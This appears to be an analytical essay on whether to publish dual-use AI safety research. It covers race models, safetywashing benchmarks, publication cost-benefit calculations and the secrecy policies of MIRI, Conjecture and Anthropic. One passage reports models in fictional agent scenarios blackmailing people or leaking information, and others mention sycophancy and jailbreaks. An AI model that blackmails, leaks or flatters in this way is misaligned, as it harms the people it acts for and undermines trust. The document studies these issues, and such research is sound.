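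Openness has advantages for safety too. Developers can test a system's capability more easily than its safety, so they are more likely to deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct them. Outside researchers may also be more interested in safety, which benefits everyone, than in making one company's system more effective. Bostrom notes that this second argument could reverse for an exceptionally altruistic group, since openness would let in less conscientious people. But he warns that most groups will consider themselves exceptional, which makes the exception an easy excuse for secrecy.

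Bostrom therefore favoured some kinds of openness over others, and called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not reveal too much about other things. A well-tested control method that is quick to apply is especially valuable to a leading developer with little time to spare. If it cuts the extra work from six months to one, a developer with a three-month lead can be careful without losing that lead.

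The dangerous valley and the safety-performance model show that "unambiguously" was too strong, because even a pure safety technique can trigger a deployment or free a company to push performance further. But Bostrom's own account of a close race gives a reason to share. Developers in such a race are likely to deploy whatever the risk, so sharing a safety technique is less likely to cause a harmful deployment that would not have happened anyway. His verdict is most convincing when the race is already out of control and fear of an accident no longer holds companies back.

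A widely shared technique could also fail everywhere at once. Bostrom observes that openness may lead developers to build their AIs from the same designs, leaving all the systems with the same flaw in their controls. He uses this point to question the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, but it applies equally to safety methods that everyone copies.

If dangerous AI is still far away, publishing results now does little harm, because they would have spread by the time it arrives anyway. A project could publish at first and stop later, as Sutskever proposed inside OpenAI in 2016. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't assure others that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

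### Who gains from published ideas

Openness could also change who wins. Bostrom illustrates this with a deliberately simple formula. Suppose building AI requires k separate ideas, and a researcher comes up with each of them at a rate of r a year. After y years, a lone researcher has had any particular idea with probability p, and a group of n researchers who share their ideas has had it with probability q:

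p = 1 − e^(−ry)

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

(In these formulas, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) Success requires all k ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability pᵏ and the group with probability qᵏ. The group is therefore (q/p)ᵏ times as likely to succeed.

If ry = 0.1, the group has ten people and three ideas are necessary, then p is about 9.5 per cent and q is about 63 per cent. The table shows the chances of success both when all three ideas are still missing and when other people have already published two of them.

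| Ideas still needed | Lone researcher | Group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | About 293 times |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | About 6.6 times |

Publication multiplies a lone researcher's chance of success by about 110, but a large closed group's by only 2.5. When the group must find every idea itself, its advantage over the lone researcher multiplies with each idea. When only one idea is missing, its advantage is a little less than the number of researchers it has. Publication therefore narrows the gap between small and large groups, which is a problem if small groups are more reckless or harder to supervise, but helpful if people are more afraid of the large ones.

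The formula also makes the proviso in Bostrom's verdict more precise. A safety result that is dual-use in the first sense may be one of the k ideas needed to build AI as well as a way to control it. If it is, publishing the result helps outsiders build AI, and helps the smallest of them most.

The formula leaves out computing power. If a developer also needs a huge number of chips, a lone researcher will not be able to compete using published ideas alone, and openness will increase the advantage of companies and governments that can afford the chips. OpenAI's early need for money to buy computing power suggests this is the more realistic case. But a late discovery that made AI much cheaper to train would make Bostrom's example relevant again.

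### Partial and complete openness

Bostrom's argument that openness makes the race closer has an exception. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research. Each gains a commercial prize by finishing ahead, but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone.

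In Gan's main example, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations.

If every company published all its capability findings immediately, the companies would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. None could get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster. Each company's research would also advance its rivals' systems, so the company would bear the full danger of its own discoveries. Gan and Bostrom can both be right, since they consider different degrees of openness. Partial sharing, which is Bostrom's case, brings rivals closer together but still rewards the one that finishes first.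 This case is much closer to current practice, because real companies publish late and keep some research private, and their foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Gan's model also allows a rough estimate of what shared safety knowledge might achieve. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If a published result gave all three companies an extra year's worth of this knowledge at the start and they kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 39 per cent. But each month of delay would then prevent less danger, so every company would have a reason to speed up, which would undo some of the benefit.

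More safety work alone reduces the chance of catastrophe far less than a common limit on speed does. When Gan has every company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent under the common limit. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan doubts that it will slow the race, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

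### What the models leave out

None of these models measures the effect of an actual safety paper. Most of their numbers and formulas were chosen to make an argument clear, and the results can reverse when a formula changes, as they did when Emery, Park and Trager added luck to the race. The experiment on falling behind tests one prediction with real people, but they played an idealised game and had no company at stake.

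Most of the models assume that developers know how dangerous their systems are. A developer that underestimates the risk could enter the valley without realising it, and a safety result that creates a false sense of security would make this more likely. A developer that overestimates the risk might hold back a system that would have benefited everyone, and a good safety result could correct the overestimate.

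The models also represent safety as a single quantity, although a method that prevents accidents may do nothing about misuse. They generally represent disaster as one event that ends the contest. But small accidents might make companies more cautious or lead governments to regulate them. A safety method that prevents only small accidents would then also remove that pressure for caution or regulation. The models mostly leave out the money a safer product earns. In Gan's model, customers use some of the computing power, but what they pay does not affect the companies' choices.

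Finally, the models compare a world in which everyone has a safety result with one in which nobody does. That difference is not the effect of publishing the result, because rivals might have found it anyway. If they would have found it six months later, publication would bring forward the harmful deployment in the valley example by only six months, and society would bear only the harm from those extra months of exposure. A developer that would have deployed anyway would be safer for the same six months. Estimating whether publication helps therefore requires knowing how long others would take to find the result, as well as the position of each developer that would use it.

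## Telling safety progress from capability progress

Models of competition between AI developers treat safety and performance as separate quantities. A researcher deciding whether to share a result has to work out how much it adds to each. Researchers usually measure both with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for scoring a model. Safety benchmarks are supposed to test properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. But if stronger models automatically do better on them, a company can train a larger model and report a higher safety score without doing any extra safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how many benchmarks allow this.

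### How closely safety scores follow capability

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. That sum, the first principal component, became each model's capability score:

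capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which had no chat training, it accounted for 78 per cent. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest chat models in the set, scored 4.85, and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56.

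The researchers then scored the same models on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher number always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the first to fifth most capable models come second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

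To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
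| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions used in scalable oversight research | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Coping with deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
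| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated highly with the models' capability. The computing power used to train a model predicted many of the scores almost as well, so anyone with a larger budget could raise those scores.

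A test's research area was a poor guide to whether its scores rose with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both belong to robustness, and ETHICS and the sycophancy test both belong to machine ethics, but in each pair one score rose with capability and the other fell. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring.

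Sometimes the choice of metric decides the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This formula is the simplified form for a model that is always equally confident. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.24. An overconfident model that is always certain and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.10, which is better, because the second part of the formula rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first part alone.

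### False security

Capability gains can pass as safety progress without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. Peers and funders may count a project as safety research because a well-known safety team did it, companies facing public pressure report whichever safety scores have gone up, and researchers describe their work in terms that funders like. In one of their examples, Google DeepMind used some questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety metric. Those questions contain enough information to work out the answer, and the benchmark's designers had included them only for comparison. Scores on them correlated with capability at 0.77.

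A misleading benchmark does harm when somebody acts on it. The developer in the dangerous valley example deploys if it thinks the risk of disaster is below 20 per cent. Suppose the true risk is 30 per cent, but the developer believes it is 10 because of a misleading benchmark, and so deploys. Society's expected value is then 20 − 1,000 × 0.3, or −280, compared with −80 if the risk had really fallen to 10 per cent. A regulator who relied on the same benchmark would make the same mistake and allow the deployment.

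Low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety score trustworthy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. R-Judge's main metric combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all of them could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

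Benchmarks can also miss important risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only known risks with predetermined triggers. Most reported simple pass rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. Pass rates also don't account for how often a danger comes up. Claude 3 Haiku refused 98 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95 per cent of hateful or toxic ones. After adjusting for how common each kind of request is in real conversations, the paper estimated that the model would answer about six times as many hateful or toxic requests as requests about self-harm.

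### How far the correlations hold

The models in Ren's study are now old, and correlations can change a great deal with the choice of models. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of R-Judge's safe records that each model correctly labelled safe. This share had a correlation of 0.85 with a test of general knowledge across their first nine models, but 0.16 across twenty. On the same twenty models, R-Judge's main metric had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. The same set of answers can therefore seem to measure capability or something quite different, depending on how the researcher scores it.

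They also placed models in fictional situations where an AI agent could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave less safely, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. When newer models were added, bringing the total to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to show that the relationship had changed. Models of similar capability from different companies also had different safety scores, so developers' choices seem to matter as well as capability.

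Other recent results also indicate that behaviour does not simply follow capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents use dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages and found that higher general ability was associated with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47) and better handling of cultural differences (0.84). It then removed the average for each model and each language, which shrank the correlations to −0.03 and 0.23. The adjusted results show that a model's unusually good performance in one language does little to predict its safety in that language. They do not refute Ren's findings, because the adjustment removes the differences between models that Ren measured. None of these studies repeats Ren's full analysis on newer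 models.

A correlation across finished models also cannot identify a cause. The most capable models are often the newest, and their developers may have given them more safety training, so a safety score could rise with capability because of that training. Likewise, if companies removed weapons knowledge from their strongest models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the test. Someone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could also pick models that produced a low correlation. Ren and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they want researchers to remeasure the correlations as training methods change.

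The harder objection is that a property can matter a lot for safety and still improve with capability. Ren and colleagues reply that such a property will improve anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that larger models will still have. That is good advice if the improvement comes before the danger and the benchmark captures catastrophic failures. They acknowledge that current alignment benchmarks would miss rare failures that persisted in stronger models.

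They also want researchers to look for training methods that make models safer as they grow. If someone found one and every company adopted it, safety scores would correlate highly with capability. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to doubt a company that presents its score as evidence of special care, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the research that produced the improvement.

### Questionnaires for a single project

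A researcher publishing one result can compare its effects on safety and capability more directly by applying the method to a model and measuring what changes. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend reporting the effect on a safety measure and on a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary images or reward in video games. They want safety research to improve the "safety-capabilities ratio", and preferably leave capability almost unchanged.

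A literal ratio of safety gains to capability gains is hard to interpret because the two are scored on different scales, and it is undefined if capability stays the same. The two measurements are more informative side by side. In image recognition, for example, more accurate classifiers usually detect anomalies better, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

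Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the safety of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway, and that plenty of neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so.

They wrote a fifteen-item questionnaire for effects that a test can't measure. Eight items concern a project's long-term effect on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capability, and the last is a space for noting doubts. Some need a written answer, and others are checkboxes where a tick is a warning sign. The table summarises their answers for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately altered pictures.

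| Item | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| How could it reduce extreme risks? | A powerful AI may exploit any flaw in the objective it is given, so objectives need to withstand attack |
| Is it implausible that a practical system could greatly outperform people at the task? | Ticked |
| Does it trade off strongly against capability or economic value? | Ticked |
| How does it help safety more than capability? | It lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training much more expensive |
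| How might it speed up capabilities? | This paper does not, but related work has improved language models |
| Does it advance the usual tasks or goals of capabilities research? | Neither box ticked |

The drawbacks of adversarial training are evidence that it won't speed up AI, but they also give companies a reason not to use it. According to the sheet, most real image classifiers aren't trained this way. A safety method with no commercial appeal may do little to improve safety, even if it also does little harm.

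The sheet also has boxes left blank because the gain in language models came from other people's papers. If the question is what publication will lead to, effects like this should count.

The answers depend on who gives them. Hendrycks and Mazeika also assessed a project of their own, a set of text adventure games for testing moral behaviour. The team had sped up text generation in a widely used software library to run the experiments faster. On the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that this helped capabilities research, but they leave the relevant box blank because other tools offered similar gains. This counterfactual argument is reasonable, but they had an interest in the answer.

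Researchers elsewhere have used the form more loosely. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) includes a completed form for its proposal to consider human values at individual, organisational, national and global levels. They answered that the work directly addresses existential risk by clarifying what any real solution would require, and that it would speed up capabilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might. The form would allow researchers to give similar answers for almost any paper.

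It would still have caught some of the cases that later caused disputes. One item lists instruction-following and helpfulness among the goals of capabilities research, so the developers of RLHF would have had to tick it. The same item would probably have missed the research on induction heads, which didn't itself improve any model but later helped others design H3.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want every technical paper on alignment to include a brief assessment of whether its technique would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI. A project could do well on the capabilities half of the questionnaire and badly on this assessment. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika judge that anomaly detection has little effect on capabilities, but they warn that it could help entrench a totalitarian regime.

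Such a statement should identify who could use the technique and what access they would need. The paper on constitutional AI included a warning of this kind but still described the method in full. Warnings help readers, but they limit publication only if someone is prepared to act on them.

### The technology tree

*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (Charlie Steiner, 2023) argues that even an accurate measure of a project's immediate effects can give the wrong answer about whether the project is good. It compares research to a strategy game in which each technology makes later ones easier to reach. Some branches end in safe superintelligent AI and others in unsafe superintelligent AI. The players include people who want knowledge for its own sake, people who want profit, people rushing to build any superintelligence, and people who want the safe kind first.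 A result is good if getting it without any research effort would make safe superintelligence more likely to come first.

A result with a better ratio of alignment progress to capability progress can still be less safe to publish. Suppose one result adds ten units of alignment progress and one of capability progress, while another adds three of each. The first has the better ratio, but it might also be the last missing part of a method for building agents that plan over many months, before anyone can control such agents. The second might lead only to a small product improvement and a better way to check a model's goals.

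Steiner worries more about research that opens up an entirely new capability than about research that makes existing products 5 per cent better. Companies mostly wanted RLHF for the purpose its inventors intended. Steiner finds this somewhat reassuring, because a method good enough to make a dangerous AI workable should also help build a safe one. But the method can also make larger systems profitable before anyone knows how to make them safe.

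Research on a component of safety has less predictable uses. Someone might study robustness as one part of an alignment plan, and others might use the results to make AI work in new settings while ignoring the rest of the plan. Alignment can also become a component, as in Steiner's example of AutoGPT, an early agent that split a job into parts and relied on a language model to do each one as instructed.

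One safety researcher can contribute a significant share of the work on a problem, even though hundreds of thousands of people work on AI. Steiner notes that one major machine-learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so a single good paper was about a fiftieth of that year's work. Safety researchers also choose problems that matter for very advanced AI and that most of the field ignores. Steiner guesses that this reduces the number of relevant researchers to about ten. There is little evidence for that number, but the reasoning is sound, because the people most worried about powerful AI are also unusually likely to work on what would make it possible.

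As Steiner concedes, nobody knows the real technology tree. Steiner advises researchers to sketch the few technologies a result might lead to, and to write down how they hope people will use the result and how others might use it. Steiner would sometimes give up a project on this basis, but not every project with a harmful use.

### A hypothetical publication decision

Christiano once proposed a rough calculation for the whole field, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adapts to a single publication. He guessed that there might be one safety researcher for every ten or every hundred people in AI. Safety researchers who ignore side effects might each speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. He also guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety by a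 month does good. If one in ten people in AI works on safety, a month of safety work then brings capabilities forward by 0.1 × 0.1, or a hundredth of a month. The harm offsets a tenth of the month gained in safety.

A particular result can be far from that average. Suppose a researcher invents an efficient way to find the training examples responsible for a model's mistakes. Safety teams could use it to trace deceptive behaviour, and product teams to clean their data. The numbers below are invented, except for the harm of capability progress, which is based on Christiano's guesses. If there is one safety researcher for every hundred people in AI, a week of capability work advances capabilities about a hundredth as far as a week of safety work advances safety. If speeding up capabilities does ten times as much harm as an equal speed-up in safety does good, the harm from a week of capability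 work is 10 × 1/100, or 0.1, of the good from a week of safety work.

| | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who use the method | 40 | 400 |
| Weeks of work saved per reader | 3 | 0.5 |
| Value of each week saved | +1 | −0.1 |
| Total | +120 | −20 |

Publication has a net benefit of 100, even though ten times as many readers use the method for capabilities. If the method also makes a new kind of training possible, so that each capabilities reader saves five weeks instead of half a week, the harm rises to 400 × 5 × 0.1, or 200, and publication has a net harm of 80. Publication breaks even when each capabilities reader saves three weeks. If half a week and five weeks are the only possibilities, the researcher should publish as long as the chance of the larger effect is below about 56 per cent.

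Judging by Steiner's argument, the number of weeks saved is the hardest figure to know, because it depends on what other people will build. The share of people in AI who are safety researchers is also uncertain. Christiano's estimate ran from one in a hundred to one in ten, depending mainly on who counts as a safety researcher. At one in ten, each week of capability work would count as a loss of 1 instead of 0.1, and the harm from publication would outweigh its benefit by 80 even with the original half-week.

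What would have happened without publication also matters. If half the readers who work on capabilities would soon have invented the method themselves, they should not count towards the harm, or should count only for the time they saved by reading about it.

Nanda objected to asking new researchers to make such estimates, saying that he struggles to predict the indirect effects of his own work and that beginners' first projects are very unlikely to do serious damage. Many beginners become so afraid of causing harm that they publish nothing and get no feedback. *The Security Mindset* replied that publication can't be undone, and Nanda answered that the same is true of almost any internet comment, so the likely size of the harm is what counts. *The Security Mindset*'s author later agreed with him, adding that excessive caution had slowed their own progress. Another commenter worried much more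 about experienced researchers who have made real headway on general problems in AI.

The calculation is therefore most useful when people who know the field apply it to important results. It mainly helps them find the input that most affects the answer. In the example, that input is how much time the method would save a product team. The researcher could ask engineers who train large models, but those engineers could then use the method even if the researcher never published it.

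## Keeping research private

It takes time to estimate the effects of every result before publishing it, and many of the estimates are guesses. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", which spared its researchers most of this work. Most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. When MIRI was called the Singularity Institute, it had decided case by case.

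Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could learn from the consequences.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI thought researchers did not yet know what they meant when they talked about aiming a very capable AI at a goal. It called its own work "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 could not say clearly what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Mathematicians later worked out a coherent answer that students now learn. MIRI's best-known result of this kind is logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner can assign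 sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Although the theory involved no practical engineering, staff anxiously checked that it was not dangerous before they released it.

In 2017 MIRI began a more ambitious programme. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted an alternative that would apply just as broadly but produce systems that people could understand and align. It was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or cost, but a new general way of building AI would interest any AI developer. Disclosure was therefore a more serious question for this programme than it had been for logical induction.

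MIRI used two analogies to explain why it could not tell whether its results would be safe to spread. One is interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If a room is 4.9 to 5.1 metres long and 3.9 to 4.1 metres wide, its area is 19.11 to 20.91 square metres. The bounds guarantee that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but they take more work to calculate than 5 × 4. Interval arithmetic cannot make a computer multiply faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like this, it would want to spread them as widely as possible.

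The other analogy is probability theory. The people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily, although it does not by itself enable anyone to write a program that recognises cats, and an engineer can write one while hardly thinking about probability. A theory of how to build alignable systems might likewise lead to new kinds of AI, perhaps many years later, and MIRI was much less sure that spreading it would do good.

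Since nobody could tell in advance which analogy would fit, MIRI favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. It noted that the argument is weaker if AGI is near, because abstract ideas take years to influence engineering. Bostrom made almost the opposite point, that publication does little harm when dangerous AI is far away, because the results would have spread by then anyway. Together, the two points imply that an abstract idea is most dangerous to publish when AGI is far enough away for people to develop the idea, but too near for others to have found it for themselves.

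MIRI also wanted the policy to keep its researchers from having "walls within their own heads". Some reported flinching away from ideas that they had not yet checked for danger, because they knew that an idea about alignment might also help capabilities. They said that they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions at retreats where everyone agreed that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, they could have an idea, share it with colleagues and consider the danger only when someone proposed to release it.

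The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports, and the retreats may have helped for other reasons. Two years later, MIRI wrote that much of the energy of research retreats probably comes from their novelty and fixed length.

MIRI also thought outsiders would lose little if it kept its research private. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. MIRI compared its unfinished ideas to Faraday's notes, which most scientists could safely ignore until someone had found the equations. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that publishing would speed up AI, because notes that nobody can use will not help a careless developer either. That fear applied mainly to a finished theory, which MIRI did not have.

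MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability. Outsiders would give it less feedback, and donors would have less information to base decisions on. The longer it kept a result private, the more likely it was that someone else would waste time finding the same thing. MIRI said these drawbacks were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier, when money was scarcer.

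### What the policy produced

In 2018 MIRI said that none of its staff expected the research to end soon, but by the end of 2020 the main project was over. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Nate Soares, then its executive director, as writing that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares was not sure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought MIRI had been moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. MIRI gave no technical account of what it had tried, so outsiders could not help work out which of Soares's three explanations was right or learn which approaches to avoid.

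MIRI did publish some other research that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

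The policy did not drive away MIRI's largest donors. MIRI reported more than $6 million in contributions for 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. Other people found the policy harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell why an organisation publishes nothing. One sceptic in an online discussion observed that it might have dangerous secrets, it might have failed to produce anything worth publishing, or its members might enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets.

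The failure of MIRI's project is only weak evidence against secrecy. Most attempts to find new foundations for a science fail, and nobody ran the same project in public for comparison. The failure also does not show whether the ideas were dangerous, because the major advances in AI after 2018 came from gradient descent, the method MIRI had hoped to replace.

By January 2024 MIRI had changed its strategy. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it put public communication ahead of research. One reason was that it had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The other was that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite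 worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Neither reason concerned secrecy, but the new strategy removed one of MIRI's arguments for it. MIRI had said in 2018 that it could stay silent because persuading people was a job for others.

### Rules at Conjecture and Anthropic

Conjecture, a London company that began work on alignment in 2022, wrote detailed rules to address a similar worry. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up AGI, such as a technique for training networks faster. Even if such a technique is already public, staff may not reveal that the company uses it or is interested in it, because that would draw attention to it. This concern has a precedent outside AI, since Al-Qaeda began to explore biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

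Conjecture classes its projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private projects are open to particular groups, which can include other organisations, and public projects are open to everyone. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, has access to everything. Any employee can ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Before a private project becomes public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree. Anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job, however senior they are.

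The lists matter because secrets are less likely to be kept when more people know them. If each person keeps every secret with probability q, and people leak independently, then n people all keep them with probability qⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the last column shows the result for a list of five.

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Chance that all five do |
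|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

The policy specifies who decides, but it gives only five examples of hazardous information and otherwise relies on the judgement of Leahy and the project leaders. Critics noted that the policy had no legal force and that Leahy might change his mind again, since he had earlier helped to found EleutherAI, which develops AI in the open. Conjecture answered that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that they could exchange secrets with more confidence. It said many expressed support but none publicly committed to adopting such rules.

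Anthropic has no default for or against publishing its research. A member of its interpretability team said in 2023 that the company considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each paper's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. It would not discuss in detail what it regards as safe, because it thought that would be irresponsible.

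Case-by-case review has let Anthropic publish a lot of interpretability research, so it avoids many of the drawbacks of MIRI's policy. But it depends on reviewers foreseeing how other people will use a paper. Before the paper on induction heads came out in March 2022, a reviewer would have had to guess that researchers elsewhere would use its tests to design H3 later that year. Outsiders also cannot check whether the reviewers are considering the company's profits as well as the world's safety.

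### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list factors that reviewers can use to predict who will gain from a result that someone could misuse. They wrote after a dispute over OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to delay releasing its larger GPT-2 models, which it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics pointed to computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. They argued that malicious people would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show how easy this was.

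Shevlane and Dafoe reply that publishing flaws works for software because of features that AI often lacks. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically over the internet. Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a voice they recognize.

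Publishing a result helps attackers less if they would have found it anyway, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. It most helps people who can apply the result but could not discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in the "Goldilocks zone". Different parts of a publication help different groups. A new insight helps strong rivals, code helps weaker ones, and a trained model's weights help people who cannot afford to train one.

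Publication is more useful to defenders if they would not have found the result themselves, if it leads many people to work on a defence, and if that defence is effective and easy to spread. But attackers may be able to use defensive knowledge too. The developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, found that the articles its detector missed were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them.

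Constitutional AI shows how much the balance depends on who the attacker is. The table applies the factors to a user who wants dangerous help from a chatbot and to an owner or government that wants the chatbot to censor its answers.

| Factor | User who wants dangerous help | Owner or government that wants censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker use the result? | Hardly, except to look for gaps in the safeguards | Yes, with access to a model's weights |
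| Could the attacker manage without it? | Yes, by finding a model with weaker safeguards | Largely, by training a model to imitate approved refusals |
| Who can use it for defence? | Every developer that trains a chatbot | Auditors, and anyone able to retrain a model with public weights |
| Does a defence exist? | Partly, since models refuse more often but clever wording can get round this | Partly, since outsiders can test the answers and sometimes undo the training |
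| Is the defence cheap to spread? | Yes, because one update reaches every user of a service | No, because people need access to another model, which a government may block |
| Balance | Favours defence | Favours attack, probably slightly |

The factors do not show which attacker matters more. They also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and better products, which Shevlane and Dafoe want people to weigh separately. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the same factors can apply to accidents if a careless developer takes the attacker's place. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases.

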